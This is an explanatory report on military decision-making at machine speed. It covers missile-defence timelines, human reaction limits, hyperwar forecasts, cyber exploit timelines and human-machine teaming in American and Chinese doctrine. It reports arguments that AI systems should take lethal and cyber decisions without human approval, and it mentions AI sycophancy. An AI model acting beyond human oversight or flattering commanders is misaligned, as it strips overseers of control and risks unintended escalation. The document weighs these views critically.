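# War at machine speed: what round-the-clock operations and human-machine teaming mean for command and control

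## What machine speed means and where people are too slow

In military writing, machine speed is a pace of sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to weigh each decision before it takes effect. Armed forces have worked at that pace since the late Cold War in a few narrow jobs, chiefly shooting down missiles. They now give software a much larger share of the work of finding, choosing and striking targets, and some of that software runs day and night. This affects command and control (C2), which is the authority to direct forces together with the people, procedures and systems through which commanders exercise it. Officers, engineers and scholars disagree about how much of that authority people can keep when the fighting moves faster than they can think.

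One engagement in the Red Sea shows how little time a crew can have to stop a missile. At about 11:30 p.m. Sanaa time on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military headquarters for the Middle East, announced little more than that, and unnamed officials gave reporters the other details. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles eight miles out or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, but this one came within a mile before the ship's last-resort gun hit it. That gun, the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, is a 20-millimetre cannon that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A senior defence official quoted in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship's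 longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, told Navy Times that one possible reason was that a missile flying very low may stay out of sight until it is close. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such Houthi missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second, which would cover the last nautical mile in about six seconds.

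### The working vocabulary

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps in attacking a target. American forces usually list six: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the damage. The whole chain may take days against a bunker, but it has to fit into a minute or two against a low-flying missile.

Tempo is the rate at which a force acts and decides relative to its opponent. A force that doubles its pace gains no tempo if its enemy does the same.

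The usual account of tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The US Marine Corps manual on command and control adopts the loop as its basic sequence, and Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, follow it. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version, in which whoever completes the loop faster wins, leaves out most of what Boyd meant. Boyd's fuller diagram centres on orientation, the step at which a person makes sense of what they see through inherited dispositions, culture, past experience and the unfolding situation. Orientation shapes what the person looks for next, which options come to mind and how they act, and the results feed back into it.

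Johnson cites critics who find the loop too simple and too focused on speed. They see little use for it beyond tactical matters such as air combat, and almost none for a government facing a nuclear crisis or an insurgency. Boyd's defenders answer that he offered an analogy for how commanders adapt, not a tested theory of victory. Even on the defenders' reading, though, the four steps do not speed up together. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to make observing, orienting and acting much faster, while deciding will still require human judgment. Johnson doubts that machines can orient. If he is right, a force that automates the rest of the loop may just take a wrong action sooner.

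Three phrases describe a person's role in this cycle. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop can watch the action and stop it. A person out of the loop has no part in the action once the system is started. A ship can use more than one of these arrangements within a single minute. For example, the captain can approve each long-range missile launch while the close-in gun fires under supervision.

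### How fast people are

People respond fastest to a signal they are already waiting for. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The average time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delay in the monitor and mouse. The room was quiet, the next bull's eye was never more than about two seconds away, and participants had only one possible response.

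Adding even the smallest choice more than doubles the response time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes a companion test in which nearly the same group pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for anything else (a blue F, an orange P or an orange F). The average rose to 550 milliseconds, and people got 6.5 per cent of the answers wrong. Both tests used volunteers doing an easy task for a few minutes; a tired crew would do worse.

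Neither experiment asks anyone to understand a situation. For that, aviation has a better guide. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), breaks down the time a pilot needs to avoid another aircraft:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Realise it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 |
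| Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

Seeing an object and moving the hand in response take half a second in total, while recognizing the object, understanding the situation and choosing a response take ten seconds. These figures originally come from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center, which gave them as typical values, so they suit rough planning better than precise comparison. Still, they show that faster displays and better buttons help so little because most of the delay is in working out what the object is and what to do about it.

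People are also limited in how much information they can process. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024; published in *Neuron* in 2025) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In its simplest example, an expert typist working at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take it in at about 12 bits a second, and a professional player of the computer game StarCraft acts at about 10. The senses collect roughly a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the measure as the uncertainty about a task's outcome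 that a person can remove each second, so striking a key harder does not count because it does not change the text.

*Technology and Command* (McClure, 2000), an early study by an American air force officer, warned that the tempo of battle might outrun a commander's OODA loop because the mind has limited "information bandwidth". It proposed that the forces think seriously about a machine commander.

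The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for laboratory choice tasks to as much as 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks that counting unconscious ones, such as walking, could push it far higher. A decision to fire or hold fire carries at most one bit, yet no captain can make ten such decisions a second. The rate matters more for checking than for deciding, because it limits how much of the evidence behind a recommendation a person can take in before answering. For a ship under attack, the ten seconds in the pilots' table are the more useful number.

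### The time budget of a ship

A ship's radar sees a low missile only when the missile comes over the horizon. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*). Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. With distance in kilometres and height in metres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √*h*. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

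distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 28 kilometres away (4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24)). A missile travelling at 306 metres a second, as in the Houthi case, covers that distance in 90 seconds, and a supersonic missile travelling at 850 metres a second covers it in 32 seconds.

The crew gets only part of that time, because the radar must pass over the missile several times before the system can confirm a track, and the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose, for illustration, that confirming the track takes 5 seconds and that the interceptor averages 800 metres a second. The time left for people to identify the missile and decide whether to fire then depends on how far away they want to hit it.

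| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 90 s | 32 s |
| Left for identifying and deciding, to hit it 13 km out | 27 s | none |
| Left for identifying and deciding, to hit it 5 km out | 63 s | 15 s |
| Left before impact if the shot at 5 km misses | 16 s | 6 s |
| Last nautical mile | 6 s | 2 s |

Destroyers had been stopping Houthi missiles at eight miles, or about 13 kilometres. A person who needs ten seconds can comfortably stop the slower missile at that distance, with time for a second attempt after a miss. Against the faster missile, that person has time for only one decision, and only by letting the missile come within 5 kilometres. If that shot fails, the missile will hit the ship in 6 seconds. Going by the pilots' table, the next human decision would come 4 seconds after that.

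Ballistic missiles leave a similarly short time to decide, but for a different reason. They arc high above the horizon, so a ship can see them from much farther away, but they travel at about five times the speed of sound. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the text of a CBS television report, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason says that he sees them one to two minutes out and has 9 to 15 seconds to choose his action. That is close to the pilots' ten seconds, though it is one officer's account of his own ship, and nobody outside the Navy has published timings to compare it with. Task & Purpose likewise reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had only seconds to detect a missile, judge whether it was inbound and pick a response.

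So people can still decide at this speed when missiles come one at a time. Navy Times, going by official statements, noted that American crews had mostly faced one or two targets at a time, and van Tol told the paper that nobody yet knew how well crews would handle salvos. The table suggests why he worried. If four of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and the captain spends ten seconds on each, the third and fourth decisions come too late for a hit at 13 kilometres. He can approve all four as a group, but then he isn't weighing each one.

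### Why some defences are already automatic

Navies faced this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when anti-ship missiles spread, and they responded by building weapons that could fire by themselves. The Phalanx gun, which has its own search and tracking radars, entered American service in 1980. In automatic mode, its computer compares the speed and course of each contact with limits the crew set beforehand. If a contact fits the profile of an incoming missile, the tracking radar locks on and the gun opens fire. The radar then tracks both the shells and the target, and the system corrects the aim until the two meet. When the target disappears, the system goes back to searching. At 75 rounds a second, the gun can fire about 450 shells while the slower missile crosses its last nautical mile, and about 160 while the faster one does.

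People still decide when to switch the gun to automatic and which contacts count as threats, and they can order it to hold fire, but they do not approve the shot. They make all their judgments before the missile appears, so the automatic mode is an early form of pre-delegation, which means authorising an action in advance, to be taken when stated conditions are met.

Longer-range defences can also fire without a human order if their crews choose. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, lets a crew write conditions under which it will launch missiles without further orders, and the Patriot ground-based system has an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Armoured vehicles have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 200 metres a second crosses 100 metres in half a second, less than the 550 milliseconds that the volunteers who sorted coloured letters needed.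 So in the early 1980s the Soviet Union fitted some tanks with Drozd, a system that detected an incoming rocket by radar and fired at it automatically. Israel's Trophy has protected tanks in the same way since about 2010.

For a ship alone at sea, or a tank in a street, there is no alternative to automatic fire in the last few seconds. Doubling the height of the ship's radar to 40 metres adds only about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile. But a radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of 235 kilometres by the same formula, which would give the ship nearly 13 minutes. A force that can pay for earlier warning can therefore give people more time to decide. Automatic defences also have the narrow job of firing at fast incoming objects on a threatening course, at short range for guns and vehicle systems, when a failure to fire could kill the crew. Even so, they have shot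 down friendly aircraft. Their record supports automatic fire in those conditions, but it is a weak precedent for software that picks out buildings or people to attack.

### Three timescales

Military decisions fall into at least three timescales, and the case for taking people out of them differs for each. But arguments about machine speed often start with the example of a missile and end with conclusions about how to conduct a war. McClure's study jumps in a few pages from the limits of short-term attention to a machine that holds command.

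The fastest timescale runs from milliseconds to seconds. It covers missile defence, much of electronic warfare, and the parts of cyber defence that must cut off an intruding program before it spreads. In electronic warfare, a radar can change frequency between one pulse and the next, and a jammer has to follow. The enemy's weapon determines how long a commander has to think, and the commander can gain time only by arranging earlier warning.

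Targeting takes minutes to hours. The Red Sea fighting is an example of the fast end. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the American carrier group there, said in the CBS report that his crews would detect a surveillance drone and come under missile attack five or ten minutes later. They concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. Five minutes is long enough to ask a question and get an answer, but not to convene a staff. At the slower end, against fixed targets, the attacker largely sets its own deadlines. A single officer who has to review a thousand proposed targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, about as long as a ship has to respond to a Houthi cruise missile. The force could allow more time for each target by striking fewer of them or assigning more reviewers, but it would lose some tempo.

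Campaigns and politics run over days to months, and faster machines may change very little at that scale. By early 2024, according to the same CBS report, the US Navy had shot down more than 95 Houthi drones and missiles, using about 100 interceptors that cost up to $4 million each. American aircraft and ships had been striking launch sites in Yemen since 11 January, but the attacks continued and the largest container lines were still sending their ships round Africa. Crews were winning engagements of a few seconds almost daily, but whether merchant ships would use the strait, which was what the crews had been sent to settle, depended on Iranian supply, insurers' willingness to accept the risk and the number of interceptors the Navy had left.

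Decisions made in seconds and decisions made over weeks can affect each other. Simonetti and Tripodi point out that the networks that let a ship share its radar picture also let a distant headquarters watch a single engagement live, so leaders whose proper work takes weeks may be tempted to bypass the officers on the spot and make decisions that take seconds. Johnson thinks tactical decisions can also affect strategy, and that confining automation to them will do little to contain its strategic effects, because a small, quick action can commit a government before the government knows about it.

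## The view that speed will push people out of military decisions

Ships' crews already let a gun fire on its own when a missile is seconds away. For 25 years, some soldiers, engineers and scholars have predicted that machines will also make most other military decisions, including many that now take hours or days. Not all of them welcome this change, but they expect armed forces to make it because each will fear being slower than its enemy.

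### A forecast repeated since 2001

A year after McClure proposed taking a machine commander seriously, Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that people would have little choice but to leave military decisions to machines. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had specialised in military intelligence, thought the weapons then in development would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would produce more information than people could handle. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, reprinted the article in 2011.

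The idea's best-known name, "hyperwar", comes from "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article by John Allen and Amir Husain in the US Naval Institute's magazine. Allen is a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), an interview about the article, Husain describes a decision cycle "so tight that it becomes almost impossible to keep humans in the loop". Commanders would still set the goals, and machines would do much of the fighting.

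Speed is only part of their case. In an extract from a later book, Husain and Allen point out that a person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, while a force can copy software onto as many cheap computers as it can buy, giving it an almost unlimited supply of decision-makers that can all act at once. A small force can beat a larger one at a single point by striking there with everything it has before the defender can reinforce, and then do the same somewhere else.

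Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, sketches how a machine might choose those points. The machine divides the battlefield into cells and uses sensors to identify each side's forces in each one. It then works out the balance of forces in every cell over a given period. A weapon counts in every cell it could affect in that time, so a hypersonic missile counts over a much wider area than a tank. The machine then looks for the smallest movement of its own forces that would do the most damage to the enemy. It could practise against itself millions of times. No commander could follow thousands of these balances as they changed. The scheme works only if the sensors correctly identify what is in each cell, and an enemy will try to fool them.

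Husain cites AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that machines can already outfight people. An AI program won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot (Husain gives the score as 5-1). The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position at every moment, which no real pilot knows. Husain, whose company develops software of this kind, acknowledges that people have questioned whether the rules were fair, but he expects AI to win eventually whatever the rules.

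Chinese officers were considering the same possibility before "On Hyperwar" appeared. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, writes in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017) that the match made a deep impression on the People's Liberation Army (PLA). She reports that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat, and cites an article that Chen Hanghui published on a Chinese military website days after the match. Kania herself writes that a time may come when "keeping a human in the loop becomes a liability".

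Later writers have extended the forecast. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop and eventually "behind" it, where they trail decisions that machines have already made. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like whale song to a fast enough computer.

The most recent and bluntest version of this view is *Humanity's Last Order*, in which the military historian James Lacey (2026) expects AI to control American military operations completely after 2030, "at least in the most crucial and decisive early engagements". He also writes that a force that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

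### The argument in four steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their reasoning comes down to this:

1. The side with the faster decision cycle wins.
2. Once machines do the rest of the work, the person is the slowest step in the cycle.
3. Some opponent will remove that step.
4. So every force that wants to win must remove it too.

According to this argument, a machine that makes somewhat worse decisions than a person could still win if it acted several times before its opponent acted once. A single dangerous opponent that gave up human control would be enough to pressure other countries to do the same, even if most of them had kept it until then.

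Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, made this case to an American defence audience. They acknowledged the moral dilemma over automated weapons, but said that America's adversaries were already investing heavily in them. If the United States fell behind, it would decide more slowly than its opponent, suffer more surprises, adapt later and hit its targets less accurately. Allen added that moving quickly would force opponents to try to shrink their decision time to nothing, until their will to fight collapsed.

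### What a faster machine does to a 60-minute cycle

Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to go from first report to decision. Staff spend 50 of those minutes collecting and sorting data, and an officer spends the other 10 weighing the result. If software makes the data work *k* times faster, the cycle takes 50/*k* + 10 minutes.

| Speed of data work | Data work | Cycle with the officer | Cycle without the officer |
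|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 50 min | 60 min | 50 min |
| 10 times faster | 5 min | 15 min | 5 min |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 10.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 10 min | 0 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that you can't speed up limits how much you gain from speeding up the rest. However good the software gets, a cycle that includes the officer takes at least 10 minutes, a sixth of the original time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on war at machine speed calls this limit a ceiling. A force can go faster only by removing the officer from the cycle.

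At first there is little reason to remove the officer. With the data work at its present speed, doing so makes a force only 1.2 times as fast. When the software is 10 times faster, removing the officer makes the force 3 times as fast, and when it is 100 times faster, 21 times. So decision-support software, which forces buy to help the officer, also makes the officer look more and more like the source of delay. Lacey credits Maven, the American military's targeting software, with making targeting five times faster, and says adding Anthropic's language model Claude brought a further tenfold gain. If both gains applied to the 50 minutes of data work in this example, it would take one minute, and the officer would account for ten of the remaining eleven minutes.

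The argument is harder to make about a person on the loop, because someone who only watches adds no delay until they step in. Lacey's claim must therefore also assume that either the machine has to slow down for the supervisor to follow it, or it runs at full speed and the supervisor sees each action too late to stop it. This fairly describes a weapon as fast as the close-in gun, but it is much less obviously true of an operation that unfolds over an hour.

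The example also leaves out the time it takes to carry out the decision. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach the target and data work is 10 times faster, the whole process takes 55 minutes with the officer and 45 without, a saving of 18 per cent. Removing the officer would save no time if they could think during the flight and call the aircraft back if necessary. The gain from automation is large only where action follows the decision almost instantly, as in some missile defence and electronic warfare, and especially in cyber operations.

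### Cyber operations as the strongest example

Software attacks have no flight time. Once a company announces a flaw in its product, attackers study the announcement or the fix and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have to install the fix before the exploit reaches them.

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that in some operations human review has become "the step that ensures we lose", because cyber defenders are running out of time. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by a group of cybersecurity researchers, for the average interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed exploit. By the article's account, that interval fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI tools have begun to find flaws and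 write repairs, but a person still has to approve each repair. A one-day review takes about 3 per cent of the defender's time when exploits appear after a month, and all of it when they appear after a day.

It adds that reviewers who repeat the machine's work throw away most of the time the machine saved, while those who don't can catch only obvious mistakes. Its example is a Microsoft programme that used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon rules, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but many escorts lacked the skill to understand what they were entering, and this kind of review adds delay and hardly any safety.

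The trend in exploit times is alarming, but it proves less than the article suggests. The one-hour and one-minute figures are projections. An average time to first exploit can include only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most disclosed flaws. An attack on a particular military network may also come later than the first exploit anywhere in the world. And approval is only one of the defender's delays. Large organisations often spend days or weeks testing a repair and installing it on thousands of machines, some of which they can't switch off whenever they like. Removing a one-hour approval from a two-week process would barely shorten it, just as faster software barely helps once the officer's ten minutes take up most of the cycle.

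The article's evidence for what AI can do by itself comes mainly from the companies that build it. Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input, and that Claude found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Google reported in 2024 that its Big Sleep system had found a flaw in SQLite, a common database program. Outsiders can check these flaws once the details are public, but it is harder for them to check how an attack would go against a network whose operators are actively defending it.

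Still, the case for dropping human approval is stronger here than anywhere else outside missile defence. The defender is protecting its own machines and can usually restore the old version if an automatic repair causes trouble, though the damage can still be large. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which customers' computers installed automatically, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The Cipher Brief itself calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from those that can spread. It argues that patching an isolated system is a different decision from choosing whom to kill, and that people should keep making the decisions in most planning, intelligence and logistics work.

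### Which steps already hold, and which depend on future AI

People are already the slowest step in some tasks. Besides the automatic missile defences, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists munitions like the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Breaking Defense (2019) adds that mass attacks by hijacked computers already move too fast for human decision-makers. These tasks are all much narrower than running a campaign.

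Whether the faster side wins is also an empirical question. People who hold this view mostly assume that it does, or cite contests like AlphaDogfight, where speed and precision are nearly all that matters.

Proponents of this view are more confident that an opponent will remove people from decisions than their evidence warrants. Breaking Defense wrote that Russia or China "may" unleash thousands of automated weapons at once, and the Cipher Brief that adversaries "may" refuse to accept the limits of human speed. Kania offers a more specific reason to expect it of China. PLA commanders prefer to keep authority at the top, and they have used modern communications to bypass their subordinates and direct units themselves, which is known as "skip-echelon command". Software that carries out orders exactly might appeal to them more than junior officers whose judgment they distrust. But the same habit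 could make them reluctant to trust a machine that decides for itself, and Kania was describing an army that was still speculating and experimenting. Lacey gives the more recent example of Ukraine, which he says is trying to hand as much of its war against Russia as possible to AI tools. But Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has reasons to do this regardless of what Russia does.

The race could begin even if none of this is true, because each side only has to believe it of the other. Critics fear that two forces acting on that belief could accidentally start a "flash war", which would escalate before any leader could intervene.

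The last step, that every force must take people out of most decisions, is the one that depends on AI nobody has built. Lacey acknowledges that today's systems are narrow and that his claims hold only once companies produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. If a machine's judgment were as good as a commander's, removing the commander would not make a force's decisions worse. Until then, the force would be accepting worse decisions to get faster ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse they are and how much harm each mistake does.

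Lacey takes his dates for AGI from the heads of the companies trying to build it. By his account, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei think it may arrive in 2026 or early 2027, Sam Altman of OpenAI says before 2030, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says 2029 or 2030. Lacey doubles the longest of these forecasts to reach 2035. Zweibelson, writing in 2023, put general AI decades away, if possible at all, and expected people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. AI has advanced quickly since then. Lacey notes that Anthropic's models already write as much as 80 per cent of their own code, though writing code under engineers' direction falls far short of commanding a force against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

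Such forecasts have failed before. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, notes that analysts in the 1960s predicted that human performance would matter much less in combat. The US Navy bought its F-4 Phantom fighters without a built-in gun because it expected missiles to decide air battles at long range. But its pilots ended up in close dogfights over Vietnam, and in 1969 the Navy opened the school now known as Topgun to train them for such fights.

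Husain is more cautious than the word "hyperwar" suggests. In the C4ISRNET interview, he said that people should decide whether to start a war, and that pulling the trigger might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and in small conflicts. He warned that giving up human control too soon would endanger safety, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. Lacey thinks officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, because they will have to express that understanding in the commander's intent, the statement of purpose that the machines receive before the fighting starts.

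## The view that human-machine teams will keep commanders in charge

In the example of the 60-minute headquarters, software that did the data work ten times faster saved 45 minutes but left the officer's ten minutes unchanged. People who predict hyperwar worry about those ten minutes, but most officials who buy the software care more about the time saved. They think machines should collect and sort the data while people judge what to do about it, so that a headquarters can speed up without handing command to machines. The military calls this division of work human-machine teaming.

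A team might also make fewer mistakes than a person or a machine working alone. If software misidentifies 5 targets in every 100 and the officer who reviews them catches 4 of those 5, only 1 wrong target in 100 gets through. But this depends on the officer having information the software lacks, such as that a clinic opened in the building last month. An officer who looks only at the same data may repeat the software's mistake.

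### What American and Chinese officials promise

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the American version of this view at a conference in May 2026, after the 38-day air war against Iran. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, he said technology should do the "very fast processing of data", while a person always analyses the situation and applies "operational art, context, and legal intent". He said people and machines both make mistakes, but he expects fewer when they work together.

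Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had made a similar promise in a video message in March, during the war. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) also reports his claim that AI tools can cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds.

Both men have a stake in the systems they were praising, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the software had produced in the war. Cooper's claim that a person has the final say could be true even if Stanley's claim that a person improves the decision is false, because an officer who approves everything still has the final say.

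The PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published a Chinese version of this view on New Year's Eve 2024. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the newspaper favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes" under human oversight. It also argued that machines should analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decision, because people cannot see how the software reaches its answers and software cannot take responsibility for them. These are different arrangements, since the machine acts after people have decided in the first and before they decide in the second. The newspaper added that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot.

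### Where Chinese officers disagree

In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reviewed articles by Chinese officers, mostly from 2018 to 2020. Iida found that most of the officers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which officers and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. One of them, Dong Jianmin, argued that the human brain cannot take in so much fast-changing information, so a commander who decides alone will decide too late. Some writers went beyond teaming to man-machine integration, a wider idea that also covers devices that connect the body or brain to machines. Xu Chunlei and two colleagues, for example, imagined a "command brain" fused with the commander's own.

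They disagreed about how much the machine should decide. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science divided command by level:

- In tactical actions such as air, missile and network defence, AI should have command authority, except where the politics are sensitive, the objective is special or the surroundings are complex.
- In campaigns, commanders could hand AI part of the planning, the choice of targets and the allocation of resources.
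- In strategy, people should keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and ends, and of weapons that can kill on a large scale.

They took tactical command to mean selecting targets and authorising attacks, the decisions Cooper reserves for people. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University went further and expected that AI might eventually make even strategic decisions without human involvement. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces replied that machines could not match human creativity, and that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Iida found no consensus among the writers, who had not even settled on one term for shared decisions. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, similarly reports that most Chinese writers keep people in command, especially of strategy, but give them only limited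 control over machines at the tactical level.

*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) says the PLA was more pragmatic about human control than Western forces were. PLA writers mostly asked which mix of people and machines would fight best, and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. They also had reason to doubt their commanders' abilities. From 2015, Chinese leaders complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Those are largely the skills that people are supposed to bring to a human-machine team. Kania adds that the PLA has made real progress since then.

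The PLA has become more insistent in print on human authority over AI. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, searched the PLA Daily for articles asserting that the commander has the final say over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share making this point rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Lim cautions that keyword counts in an official newspaper show what the institution is willing to commit itself to, not what officers believe.

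Lim also thinks that Xi Jinping is undermining the arrangement. Five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, including its most experienced commanders. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may report what Xi wants to hear, and planning software that relies on their readiness reports would reproduce any falsehoods in them. Software that works mainly from sensors, such as a program that spots submarines, would be much less affected.

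Software can also give a commander false reassurance. The South China Morning Post reported a warning in PLA Daily about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. Other PLA writers want AI to estimate whether a commander's chosen action will succeed and to suggest improvements (NDU Press, 2025), but a sycophantic model would be useless for that.

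### Why cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that better machines might make people more important in war. Their essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, such as recognising a tank in a photograph. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes the other parts of a decision more valuable.

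For example, suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a lorry is a missile launcher. Call the harm from leaving a real launcher alone *L*, and the harm from striking an innocent lorry *W*. If nothing else matters, striking is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

A commander who thinks the wrongful strike would be nine times as bad as the missed launcher should strike only above 90 per cent. One who thinks they would be equally bad should strike above 50 per cent. If the software reports 80 per cent, the first should hold fire and the second should strike. Better sensors may change the 80 per cent figure, but they can't determine what *W* and *L* should be. The laws of war also rule out some strikes whatever the numbers.

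Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgement to bread and butter, because when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. When software can assess a thousand lorries instead of ten, somebody has to supply values of *W* and *L* for all thousand. If the values are the same for every lorry, a commander can set the threshold once and let the machine apply it, which concentrates authority at the top. If one lorry is in open desert and the next is beside a hospital, people have to judge them separately, and much of that work will fall to junior staff who know the local situation.

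How far a force can automate a task therefore depends on how good its data is and how clearly it can state its goals:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can work alone (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (it may hit the wrong target) |
| **Difficult judgements** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

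Shooting down a missile over open sea belongs near the top left of the table, which fits the long use of automatic guns at sea. But a task can move to another part of the table during a war. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will change its behaviour, and the software's training data will no longer describe that behaviour. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack people's judgement directly, through disinformation and by stirring up moral controversy. They think this could make wars longer and less decisive. In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that armies adopting AI will probably make their procedures more bureaucratic so that the software can work, and may end up with more administration than they can manage.

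This argument shows why armies will need more human judgement, but not that they will employ enough people to provide it. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of a thousand targets would need 167 hours. Finishing in a day would take seven officers working at any one time, or 21 in eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a large air force, but the officers would need to know the law, the area and the software's weaknesses, and a force that buys AI to cut staff may not keep them.

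Johnson agrees that people will matter more but is less confident that the work can be divided this way. He doubts Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that the orientation step of Boyd's loop is a kind of prediction that machines can increasingly do. If he is right, software that prepares an officer's picture of the situation influences the decision before the officer starts to judge. He expects it to become hard to tell where machine analysis ends and human decision begins.

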